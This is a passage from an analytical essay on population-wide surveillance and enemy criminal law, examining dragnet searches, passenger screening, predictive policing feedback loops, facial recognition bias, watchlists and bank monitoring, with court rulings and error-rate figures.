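A Moroccan student at the university in Duisburg, born in 1978, challenged the Düsseldorf order. State law then allowed a dragnet search only to avert a present danger to the state or to someone's life, health or liberty. The Düsseldorf court conceded that nobody could predict an imminent attack, but it pointed to the approaching war in Afghanistan and to 42 people in the state whom the police suspected of links to Osama bin Laden's network. It reasoned that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it had to be.

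The appeal court went further and held that a remote possibility of a catastrophic attack was enough. It admitted that the student had not caused the danger, but found that he had a weak connection to it because the police had listed his nationality as suspicious. This reasoning was circular in the way that Ambos criticised in enemy criminal law, because the police's own list was the reason for searching the people on it.

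In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned these decisions by six votes to two. It upheld the law but rejected the lower courts' reading of it. It held that a dragnet search requires at least a concrete danger in the sense of police law. Neither the general threat of terrorism since 2001 nor international tension met this test. The police would have needed further facts, such as signs that someone was preparing an attack.

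The judges accepted that a search can be lawful even if it produces few useful results, so the failure to find sleepers did not decide the case. They objected mainly that the police had used sensitive details such as religion to search people who had no connection with any danger, and had exposed them to further investigation and public stigma. Without the requirement of a concrete danger, the power would also have had no limit, because the police could cite the general threat of terrorism to claim they needed almost any data. The judges rejected the idea that probability becomes irrelevant when a threat is terrible enough.

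The judges also noticed that these searches made conformity a ground for attention, because sleepers supposedly behave like everyone else. This reverses Jakobs' idea of cognitive assurance, which most people provide by living unremarkably. A student who passed his exams and paid his rent provided that assurance, but the police expected a sleeper to do the same, so his good conduct could not clear him.

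Justice Evelyn Haas, who dissented, thought the search hardly affected people. The authorities already had the data, and she argued that people remained effectively anonymous in such a mass of records until the police narrowed the list to fewer than a hundred. In her view, the state protects freedom by providing security, and a search that has to wait for a present danger comes too late.

Her last point is strong, and the majority partly agreed. They held that the constitution does not require harm to be imminent, and that sleepers could be a lasting danger if specific facts showed that they existed. Her point about anonymity is less convincing, because the police had already put about 11,000 named records from one state into a database called "Sleepers". The police had deleted the data and written to everyone concerned by the time of the ruling.

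### How a flight booking becomes a flag

The EU screens air passengers continuously, unlike the dragnet, which was a single operation. When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which can include the itinerary, contact details, means of payment and luggage. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send these records to a national Passenger Information Unit for every flight between the EU and the rest of the world. Member states can extend this requirement to flights within the EU.

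In a review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) describes two kinds of automated check. The first compares passengers with databases of wanted people and of objects such as stolen passports. The second looks for combinations of risk indicators that experts have chosen from the habits of known offenders. A passenger may match because he used a travel agency popular with traffickers or took a longer and more expensive route than a tourist or business traveller would choose. Luggage that does not suit the length of the trip or a ticket bought with a suspected trafficker's credit card can also count.

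Staff must review every match by hand before passing it to the police, customs or another authority. The directive also forbids criteria based on race, religion, political opinions or health, among other things, so the main criterion of the German dragnet would be unlawful under it.

As with bank payments, checking passengers against a list can only find people whom some authority already wants. The Commission's examples include a fugitive already sentenced to six years for drug offences, whom police arrested as he landed. Risk indicators are meant to find people whom nobody suspects yet, and the base rate matters much more in that search. The Commission reports that the indicators have also led to arrests, but it does not say how many innocent passengers matched them.

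### What the reviewers confirm

The Commission collected figures for all matches together. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had received, and the units passed on 0.11% after manual review. For every million passengers, the software flagged 5,900, and staff discarded about 4,800 of those flags. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25%, and reviewers confirmed 0.04%.

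The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) concluded from this document that at least five out of six matches in those two years were wrong. That is right for 2018, but the published percentages for 2019 give a slightly lower share, just over four out of five.

Neither figure shows how many of the confirmed matches were terrorists or serious criminals. A reviewer may confirm only that a passenger is the person on a list, or that an odd itinerary deserves a closer look. The units themselves often do not know what happened next, and they told the Commission that the police gave them little feedback. The share of correct flags, as the formula defines it, could therefore be far below one in five.

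The Commission took the small percentages as evidence that the system delivers "targeted results". The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, answered in a letter that the few success stories had to be weighed against the mass of data processed. The percentages show that most travellers never come to an official's attention, but there are so many travellers that even a tiny percentage can mean a great many people.

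Recent error rates are scarce because the directive does not require governments to report false alarms. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) therefore assumes an accuracy of 99.9% and estimates that the system would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers in the EU each year. This estimate may be too low, since it implies 1,000 false alarms per million passengers, and reviewers in 2019 discarded alerts at nearly five times that rate.

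### The 2022 ruling on passenger data

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that carried out the directive. In June 2022 the Court of Justice described the system as "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance of everyone who travels by air, but upheld the directive on condition that governments interpret it narrowly. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) allows a country to screen all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise the country may screen only particular routes or airports that it has specific reasons to select.

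The CJEU also restricted the automated checks. Units may compare passengers only with databases of wanted people and objects, not with whatever files the intelligence services hold. The criteria must include factors in a passenger's favour as well as factors against him, unlike the American points guide for Tren de Aragua, in which no item subtracted points. They must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and even neutrally worded criteria must not put a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

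Because the directive uses the term "pre-determined" criteria, the judges concluded that units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or how much each one counts, without human intervention. They also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, an official cannot properly review the match and the passenger cannot challenge it in court. Wernick and colleagues think the ruling still allows a system that learns, provided its results can be explained and people can intervene.

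The judges held that false alarms on this scale limited the system's usefulness but did not make it unsuitable, because it had identified some dangerous passengers. They said its suitability "essentially depends" on the human review. Staff need clear criteria for that review and may pass on a match only if it gives rise to a reasonable suspicion. The authorities may not take any decision that seriously affects someone based on the automated result alone.

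Wernick and colleagues complain that the court ignored the base-rate fallacy and that its safeguards rest on a "legal fiction". The first criticism is a little unfair, because the judges cited the share of wrong matches and built their safeguards around it. But they did not ask how reliable the reviewers are, or how many innocent people a unit may flag to find one offender. Governments have also been slow to adapt. Nearly three years after the ruling, the EDPB was still recommending how they should apply it, including to flights within the EU and to how long units may keep the data, in *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025).

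### How many false alarms would travellers accept?

A government might answer that travellers will tolerate false alarms for the sake of security. Wernick and colleagues tested this in Finland in April 2023 with an online survey of 1,550 adults, whom a market research company selected to represent the population. They randomly assigned 772 people to questions about air travel and 778 to the same questions about ferries.

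Each participant read about 200 passengers, some of whom a computer had flagged. Police officers had then checked the flagged passengers and found between 0 and 4 real threats and between 1 and 30 false alarms, with the numbers varying at random. Participants had to choose between identifying threats, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts. If someone saw 10 false alarms, for example, the researchers inferred that she would accept more than 10 if she chose security and fewer if she chose privacy. They combined all the answers in a statistical model to estimate how many false alarms people would accept.

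People accepted an estimated 26 or so false alarms per 200 passengers (13%) for air travel and about 22 (11%) for ferries. Women accepted more than men. Finnish men accepted the fewest, at nearly 10% for ferries. By comparison, EU reviewers discarded wrong matches for about 0.5% of passengers in 2019.

The number of real threats in the story made no measurable difference to the answers. People who read that the search had found nobody were about as tolerant as those who read that it had found four offenders. This suggests that they were endorsing security in general rather than weighing what this search had achieved against its errors.

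The exact percentages deserve some caution because no participant saw more than 30 false alarms, so an estimate of 26 is near the edge of what the survey tested. In the story, the police also always recognised innocent passengers in the end. Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, and only about 2% of participants said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. Wernick and colleagues wonder whether people can properly take account of harm to someone else's privacy. The survey is good evidence that most Finns do not feel accused by passenger screening, as Hadjimatheou would expect, but much weaker evidence that people flagged by the software would feel the same.

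### A flag as a lead

Defenders of these searches answer the arithmetic better when they argue that a flag is only a lead for a human to check, and that most leads in ordinary police work prove useless too. Detectives who appeal for witnesses to a murder may receive hundreds of useless calls, but nobody thinks they should stop appealing. On this view, it hardly matters that 99% of flags are wrong, provided officials catch the mistakes before anyone is harmed.

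The figures partly support this. In North Rhine-Westphalia, officers reduced 11,004 matches to 72 cases and then to eight people. The units that check air passenger data discard most of their matches, usually without the traveller noticing. Treating every match as proof of guilt would have been disastrous, but officials did not do so in either case.

But checking a lead means looking more closely at someone, who in a search of this kind is nearly always innocent. German police kept most of the student records for well over a year while they checked them. The CJEU observed that each match leads to a careful analysis of the passenger's data. A traveller may be flagged only because their habits resemble other people's, whereas a caller to a murder inquiry at least claims to have seen something.

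Reviewers also find some errors much more easily than others. A date of birth can clear a passenger who shares a fugitive's name, but a booking may contain nothing to prove that a man with an odd route and little luggage is not a smuggler. It is hard to imagine what could have proved that someone was not a sleeper, since sleepers by definition behaved normally.

The searches can therefore find enemies in Jakobs' sense mainly where a court or police force has already identified them and put their names on a list. Given the arithmetic, someone who merely matches a risk profile is very unlikely to have lastingly turned away from the law, so an official who treated the flagged people as enemies would nearly always be treating a citizen as one.

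Better evidence about passenger screening would not be hard to collect. The European Commission is evaluating the directive again, according to its *Passenger name record (PNR)* page. It could publish separate figures for list matches and for risk indicators, and follow confirmed matches until the police charge the passengers or drop the matter.

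## Whether the burden falls on everyone or on racial and religious minorities

Searches of whole populations mostly flag innocent people, but they can flag some innocent people far more often than others. The claim that enemy criminal law extends to mass surveillance can therefore mean either that surveillance turns everyone into a suspect or that it marks members of some groups as enemies while the rest of the population hardly notices.

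In *Nightmarish Implements*, a 2021 review of Sarah Brayne's book on data and the Los Angeles police, the legal scholar Stephen Galoob describes both possibilities as nightmares. American police need a reason to suspect a particular person before they stop or search him. In the first nightmare, this rule no longer protects anyone from arbitrary power. In the second, which Galoob thinks would be even worse, the law lets officials dominate only some people, and nobody else can see it happening.

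A simple test is to compare how often a system flags two neighbours with similar habits but different racial or religious backgrounds. The rates should be about equal if the burden falls on everyone, and there should be a lasting gap if it falls on minorities. A burden on minorities would also be harder to correct politically, because most voters would not experience it.

### Profiling by trait and by proxy

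Officials racially profile someone when they treat his race, ethnicity, religion or national origin as a reason to suspect him. Looking for a tall white man because a witness saw one running from a robbery is not profiling, since that description concerns a particular offender.

Profiling is direct if a trait such as religion or ethnicity is one of the criteria, as religion was in the German search for sleepers. It works by proxy if the criteria omit the trait but include something closely associated with it, such as a postcode, a first name or regular payments to relatives in Somalia. A bank's program can therefore flag Somali customers more often than others without any information about ethnicity.

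Profiling by proxy is harder to judge because a proxy may also help predict risk. Payments to a war zone may be slightly more likely than others to fund an armed group, even if nearly all of them pay for food and school fees. Deleting ethnicity from the data doesn't solve the problem if the remaining details reveal it. It also makes disparities harder to measure, since an auditor has to know which group people belong to in order to compare how often the system flags each group.

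Police records are an especially awkward proxy because they partly reflect where officers have chosen to look. Brayne studied Operation LASER, a Los Angeles programme that gave people points for risk factors, including a point for each recorded encounter with the police. Officers received bulletins about "chronic offenders" who were not wanted for any particular crime. If an officer stopped a man because he lived on a heavily patrolled street, the stop raised his score and gave the next officer a reason to stop him. Brayne describes a "ratchet effect", in which surveillance of racial minorities increases without evidence to justify the increase. The police department formally cancelled the programme in 2019.

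### How old records steer new patrols

The same thing can happen to whole districts. Imagine that people in Hillside and Riverside commit the same number of offences, but the police have recorded 60 in Hillside and 40 in Riverside because they used to patrol Hillside more heavily. A program now assigns ten patrols a month in proportion to those records, six to Hillside and four to Riverside. Each patrol finds five offences, so after a month the police add 30 offences to Hillside's record and 20 to Riverside's. This seems to confirm that Hillside has 50% more crime than Riverside.

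| Rule for sending the ten patrols | Hillside's records after a year | Riverside's records after a year | Hillside's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 420 | 280 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 660 | 40 | 94% |
| In proportion, and residents of each district also report 25 offences a month | 690 | 610 | 53% |
| In proportion, but the program discounts finds in the more heavily patrolled district | 208 | 188 | 53% |

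Under the first rule, the gap grows from 20 recorded offences to 140, and the program's results never reflect that the districts are alike. This happens even though nobody in the example is prejudiced and every recorded offence took place.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove this by modelling the police records as an urn of coloured balls. Each recorded offence in Hillside is a red ball, and each one in Riverside is a black ball. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines where an officer goes. The ball goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds an offence, another ball of the same colour goes in with it. When both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls depends only on the starting balls and on luck. It is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red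 and black balls. If the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls, Hillside's long-run share will average 60% and fall between about 50% and 70% in roughly 95% of cases.

A small real difference makes the result more extreme. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding an offence on each visit to one district and an 11% chance in the other. A fair split would send about 52% of patrols to the second district. In the model, that district eventually gets all of them, because each visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes another visit more likely.

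Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, that the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study of PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program. One area had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had seven, but estimates based on public health data put drug use in the first area at only about 1.6 times the level in the second. A fair split would have given the first area 61% of the patrols, but the model gave it all of them. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) concludes from Lum and Isaac's work that PredPol would mark mainly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots. These were simulations, so they show what could happen, not what the Oakland police did.

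The loop depends on how the police learn about offences. Victims usually report burglaries, if only to claim insurance, but people who buy drugs rarely report the sale, so a program that forecasts burglaries is much less prone to the loop than one trained on drug arrests. If offending and reporting are equal in both districts, as in the third row of the table, residents' reports gradually correct the records. If offending differs, Ensign and colleagues find that reports reduce the distortion but do not remove it.

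They also propose the correction in the last row, in which the program keeps each find with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the first month, it would keep 40% of Hillside's 30 finds and 60% of Riverside's 20, which is 12 from each. In their simulations, this brought the predictions close to the true crime rates.

Another assumption in the model is that each extra patrol finds as much as the one before it. In practice, a tenth patrol on the same streets may find very little or frighten offenders away, and the district's record would then grow more slowly.

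A field trial in Los Angeles suggests that predictive software does not always add bias to existing policing. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared days when officers followed an algorithm's predictions with days when they followed maps drawn by crime analysts. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly. Two of the three researchers had helped to found the predictive policing company PredPol, but their result is plausible because the trial concerned burglary and car crime, which victims tend to report. The trial can't show that existing practice was fair, because the analysts worked from the same kind of records as the algorithm.

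### Chicago's list and the Dutch benefits system

In 2013 the Chicago police began listing people likely to be involved in a shooting. Sheehey (2018), in *Algorithmic paranoia*, notes that this Strategic Subject List did not distinguish likely victims from likely offenders, so both received more police attention. Officers warned people with high scores that they would face heavier penalties if they committed a crime. Sheehey argues that the list predicted future crime from people's criminal pasts, which already reflected racial profiling by the Chicago police.

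Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation evaluated the first version in 2016. They compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not. Being on the list made no measurable difference to someone's chance of being shot or killed, but the police arrested people on it for shootings more often than the comparison group. The evaluators suspected that officers had used the list to look for suspects after a shooting. Of 405 people murdered in the city over about a year, only three had been on the list.

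The department expanded the list anyway, and a later version scored nearly 400,000 people. The formula did not include race, but *Chicago* magazine calculated in 2017 that 56% of the city's Black men in their twenties had a score. The department stopped using the scores in late 2019. The city's inspector general then criticised them as unreliable and warned that they might have penalised people for arrests that never led to a conviction.

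The evaluation only partly supports Sheehey's argument. The list apparently changed whom the police arrested, but the figures do not show whether those people were innocent. According to the same figures, the warnings and extra attention protected no one, although protection was the best argument for putting likely victims on the list.

The Dutch tax authority profiled applicants for childcare benefit with a self-learning program that chose which applications officials should check by hand. From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An applicant without it was more likely to face a check than a Dutch applicant who had made the same small mistake. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why the program had given someone a high score.

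Officials often stopped the payments and demanded the whole benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a minor error. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros. The state has since had to compensate tens of thousands of parents.

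The program was only partly to blame. Before it began to use nationality, officials had already singled out hundreds of parents by hand because they used a childminding agency under investigation. For years, the courts had also accepted the tax authority's harsh reading of the repayment rules. But the case shows the harm profiling can do when officials treat a flag as a sign of fraud and nobody can explain why a person was flagged.

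### Errors in face searches

Some of the most detailed recent figures on errors by ethnic group come from facial recognition in Britain. The software scores how similar two faces are, and the police choose the threshold above which it reports a match. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent people who resemble them.

British police use facial recognition software around 25,000 times a month to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory, a government laboratory, tested the software using pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by gender and ethnic group (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025).

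| Group | Searches that suggested a wrong person, threshold 0.8 | Searches that found the right person, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The first column of figures covers searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was wrong. At the lower threshold, the software was more than 130 times as likely to suggest a wrong person for a Black face as for a white one. The rate of wrong suggestions was highest for Black women, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At the higher threshold, the software made no wrong suggestions, but it missed some people who were in the database, and it missed Black people most often.

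As the laboratory points out, a wrong suggestion affects the person in the database whose photograph comes up, not the unknown person in the picture. This search therefore puts at risk only people the police have taken into custody before, including any they later released without charge.

In December 2025 the Home Office responded in *Summary* (2025) that it had bought a replacement algorithm, which could run at settings with no significant differences between groups. It also said that trained staff and an investigator review every match. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data regulator, said in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

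A year later, in November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries. The inspectors also found custody pictures that forces should have deleted.

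Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist. From September 2024 to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police in London scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The system produced false alerts for ten people, eight of them Black. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes.

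The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* recounts that the force has also said the National Physical Laboratory found its system balanced at the thresholds it uses. The claim about significance is hard to accept. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black. Even if Black people had made up 40% of those passing the cameras, a system that treated everyone alike would make at least eight of its ten mistakes about them only around 1% of the time. The result would be unremarkable only if about half the passers-by were Black. A watchlist with many Black faces might explain the imbalance, because the software would have more chances to confuse a Black passer-by with someone on it. Still, the system made only ten mistakes in three million scans, so this disparity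 affected very few people.

Essex Police uses different software, which University of Cambridge researchers tested by having 188 actors walk past its cameras in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The system recognised about half of the actors on the watchlist, and it recognised Black actors significantly more often than others. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports that Black people accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations, or 23.8%, and that the researchers called the finding on misidentifications "suggestive rather than conclusive". If the system were equally likely to misidentify anyone, four or more of the six would be Black about 3% of the time.

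If cameras recognise Black people more reliably than others, the police will catch Black offenders more often than others wanted for the same offence. Each man they catch may be correctly identified, and he can hardly complain that the police found him. Singelnstein expects this kind of unequal selection from automated control, although here it can arise even if nobody chose the criteria badly.

A second test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), gave a more reassuring result. At a threshold of 55, the same software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that could have been due to chance. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, it produced a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by. Even with a watchlist ten times as long, only three volunteers triggered a false alert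 at this threshold, too few to show whether false alerts were equally common in every group. At a threshold of 50, there were more false alerts, the differences between groups became significant, and the laboratory judged the system "not equitable".

### Who gets scanned

Officers choose whom to scan, and tests of the software do not measure those choices. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a smartphone and compare the face with custody pictures. They did this to 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people scanned but only about 7% of the area's population.

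Officers mostly scan people they suspect of an offence, so arrests are a fairer comparison than population. Ethnic minorities made up 11% of those arrested but 24% of the 271 people scanned, or about 65 people. Relative to their share of arrests, they were still about two and a half times as likely as everyone else to be scanned. The numbers are small, and arrests may themselves reflect where and whom the police watch. The force said the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach.

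Camera locations may also matter. A report by the Green politician Zoë Garbett found that more than half of the Metropolitan Police's live deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). Randomly chosen areas might produce a share not far below half, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The police also say they use the cameras where they expect to find wanted people.

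During a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026, US immigration agents carried a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which let them scan the face of anyone they met and search several government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that such scans affect both immigrants and citizens but burden Black migrants most. As in South Wales, an official chooses whose face to scan, so even perfectly accurate software would reproduce that official's prejudices.

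### Auditing software and auditing officers

Defenders of these tools reply that officers profiled people long before they had software, and that software is easier to check. Researchers can send the same 188 actors past a camera and count its mistakes, but they could hardly test every officer this way. People are also poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. The University of Reading cites two standard tests in which human error rates reached 32.5% and 34%. These errors are also unevenly distributed, according to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament.

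Some research suggests that statistical predictions could reduce racial disparities. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied stops in New York in which officers suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. In more than 40% of these stops, the chance of finding one was below 1%, and officers disproportionately stopped Black and Hispanic people on such weak grounds. The researchers calculated that police could have recovered most of the weapons, with a smaller racial disparity, by making only the 6% of stops most likely to find one. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions in New York and found that an algorithm could have reduced the number of jailed defendants by up to 42% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

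Both studies calculated what would have happened if officials had followed a model, but officials might not follow it. In the New York example, most of the benefit comes from making far fewer stops, so a police force that used the same model to find additional people to stop would lose much of it.

The Essex case shows how an audit can work. After receiving the Cambridge results, the force paused its cameras, consulted its supplier and outside advisers, and decided to operate at a threshold of 55. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that the force's own data show no disparity between groups in alerts, interventions or arrests. It also says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is difficult to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' remark that the imbalance was unlikely to be due to chance alone. The force does not routinely record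 the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so outsiders can't tell whether a group's share of the alerts results from the software or from who is on the list.

An audit also helps only if the police act on the result. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces lobbied to keep using a version of the national database search they knew was biased, because the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) has since promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog. If the watchdog could order forces to change the threshold, it would have a remedy for biased software that hardly exists for an officer's prejudices, but it would also need to examine who is on the watchlists and whom officers choose to scan.

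### Group suspicion and Jakobs' enemy

The evidence favours a weaker form of the second version of the extension claim. Live cameras and benefits programs check nearly everyone within reach, which fits the first version, but the flags, errors and extra checks fall unevenly. Ethnic minorities bore more of them in Chicago, the Netherlands and South Wales. However, the Los Angeles trial found no added disparity, and the live system in Essex performed acceptably in one of its two tests. There is much less evidence about religion, because the British tests measured differences only by ethnicity, gender and age. The German dragnet is the clearest case of officials searching for people by their faith.

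These systems usually don't go so far as to mark whole groups as *enemies*. A five-minute conversation after a false alert in London doesn't change someone's legal standing. The Dutch parents came closer to enemy status, because officials treated them as cheats and took away money they needed to live on. States can similarly use someone's nationality to withdraw protection in immigration law.

Group suspicion also conflicts with Jakobs' theory, in which people become enemies through their own lasting break with the law. A Turkish mother in Rotterdam had made no such break, and her passport was no evidence of her attitude to Dutch law. She is more like Carl Schmitt's stranger, who need not have committed any crime, than the terrorist Jakobs had in mind. Watchlists are closer to Jakobs' theory to the extent that they list people for something they did, but a passer-by who merely looks like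 someone on the list has not done that thing. The Chicago list fits the theory least well in one respect, because being the victim of a shooting could also raise someone's score.

Jakobs' defenders could point out that every forecast relies on groups. A court that orders preventive detention also predicts what a man will do partly from how similar offenders have behaved. But the court compares him with people who share his record of serious crimes, which he could have avoided by obeying the law. He had no control over being born in Ankara or growing up in a heavily patrolled district.

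Jakobs says citizens owe one another cognitive assurance, meaning grounds for trusting that they will obey the law. This requirement is easier to misuse against minorities than his definition of the enemy. If officials expect less lawful behaviour from one group, its members have to provide more evidence than their neighbours to earn the same trust. Jakobs gives no reason why anyone should owe more assurance because of their origin, but he also sets no standard of proof that would stop officials from asking for more.

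## What happens after a person is flagged

When London's cameras wrongly matched passers-by to wanted people, officers spoke to some of them for a few minutes and let them go. In Xinjiang, in western China, a flag in a police database could lead to months in a camp. Both systems searched large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong, so whether someone is treated as an enemy depends mostly on the consequences of being flagged.

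Jakobs' four marks of enemy criminal law (earlier punishment, undiminished sentences, the language of combat and fewer procedural rights) help to compare such cases. But they describe criminal statutes, so they fit less well when, for example, a bank closes an account, which involves no criminal sentence. His idea that the enemy loses part of his standing as a person applies more widely.

### Terrorism watchlists and the No Fly List

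The FBI's Threat Screening Center keeps the US government's terrorist watchlist. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people, and the centre accepts or rejects each nomination. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist*, a 2025 report by Congress's auditors, most entries require a "reasonable suspicion" that the person has engaged, is engaging or intends to engage in terrorism, including by preparing or aiding it. No judge approves the listing. One part of the list also includes people who do not meet this standard but are connected with someone who does.

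The consequences vary. People on the No Fly List cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States. To be put on that list, they must also seem to pose a particular kind of violent threat. People on the Selectee List face extra searches at airports, and sometimes an air marshal joins their flight. Permanent residents elsewhere on the watchlist may be refused citizenship or entry to the country. Agencies also consult the watchlist when they issue passports, visas and security clearances. If local police stop a listed driver for speeding, the FBI tells them to approach him with caution and not to mention the list.

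The US terrorism watchlist grew from about 120,000 people in 2003 to some 2 million by the end of 2023, including thousands of Americans (CBS News, 2023). Russ Travers, who helped to create it, said that a listing does not make someone a terrorist and means only that an agency thinks the person "needs a closer look". But the consequences can be more serious than that phrase suggests, such as being unable to fly home. Security officials admitted that some people should probably come off the list, but said there were too few staff to audit every file regularly, according to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023). The FBI had begun to require more identifying details and planned to remove older entries that lacked them.

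A government can also enlarge the category by redefining terrorism. Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026*, reported that border officials were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, 16 times as many as before, because the government had designated drug cartels as terrorist organisations. A cartel smuggler may be dangerous, but he wants money, like the nephew in Jakobs' example, and need not reject the legal order.

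The immigration agency ICE also supplies names for the watchlist. Klippenstein (2026), in *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort*, found a contractor advertising for an analyst to nominate people on ICE's behalf. The advertisement does not reveal whom ICE wants to list, and the Department of Homeland Security denies running a database of "domestic terrorists".

### Getting off the list

The government normally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the watchlist, because a terrorist who knew he was listed might destroy evidence or change his plans. Travellers who run into trouble can complain to the Department of Homeland Security. Between December 2021 and September 2023, citizens and permanent residents made about 20,000 complaints, of which only 289 concerned the watchlist. Many of the others came from people whom airport staff had searched at random. The secrecy evidently leaves many people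 who are not suspects wondering whether they are.

Of the 289 people who complained, officials had confused 21 with somebody on the list. They removed 88 of the 268 who were on it, about one in three, and moved nine to a less restrictive category. The removals do not prove that the original listings were mistakes, because circumstances change. The rate also may not hold for the whole list, because people with good cases are probably more likely to complain. Most people on the list, however, did not know they had a reason to complain, because nobody had told them they were listed.

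In 2014 a federal court in Oregon held that the complaints procedure denied travellers due process. Since then, US citizens and permanent residents who are refused boarding have been able to learn whether they are on the No Fly List and, where the government thinks it safe, why. For Americans, Sudhakar and Singh's complaint that travellers on the list do not know anyone suspects them was therefore already out of date in 2018. Few people have used this procedure; GAO counted nine requests in the same period, and eight were still open at the end of it. Most people on the watchlist are foreigners living abroad, who have no such right.

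Other rulings show how slow and uneven the remedy is:

- In November 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport two months later. She learned of the mistake only after her lawsuit reached trial, nine years after the agent made it.
- In 2019 a federal appeals court accepted the revised procedure, although the government could still keep some of its reasons secret.
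- In 2021 another appeals court ruled, in *Elhady v. Kable*, that delays and extra searches did not take away any liberty the constitution protects. People on the watchlist who could still fly therefore had no right to a hearing.
- In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the case of an American who said that agents had offered to take him off the No Fly List if he became an informant. The government had since removed him and argued that the case was over. The justices unanimously disagreed, because it had not shown that it would not list him again for the same reasons.

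The ruling in *Elhady* draws a defensible line between being searched and being excluded, but it treats each delay as an isolated event. If officers take someone aside at every border for ten years, he has in effect a lower standing than other travellers, and nobody has to justify that to him.

### How a bank comes to suspect a customer

Banks monitor every customer's payments, so they affect far more people than the No Fly List. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) describes how machine learning is changing what it means for a bank to suspect someone.

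Older monitoring programs apply fixed rules. A bank might flag every cash deposit above a certain sum, and an employee then decides whether each deposit looks unusual for that customer. The suspicion concerns a particular transaction. Newer programs learn patterns from large amounts of data, often without anyone first defining what counts as suspicious. Many examine networks of accounts, because launderers split money into payments that look harmless individually.

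A rule about large sums would not flag the woman who sends her cousin 900 euros, but a network model may raise her score because the cousin's account also receives money from two people whom another bank has reported. If a third such person pays the cousin next month, the woman's score may rise again even though she has sent nothing more. She cannot prevent this by behaving well, because it results from what other people do. Pavlidis and colleagues conclude that suspicion turns from an occasional judgment into a continuous condition.

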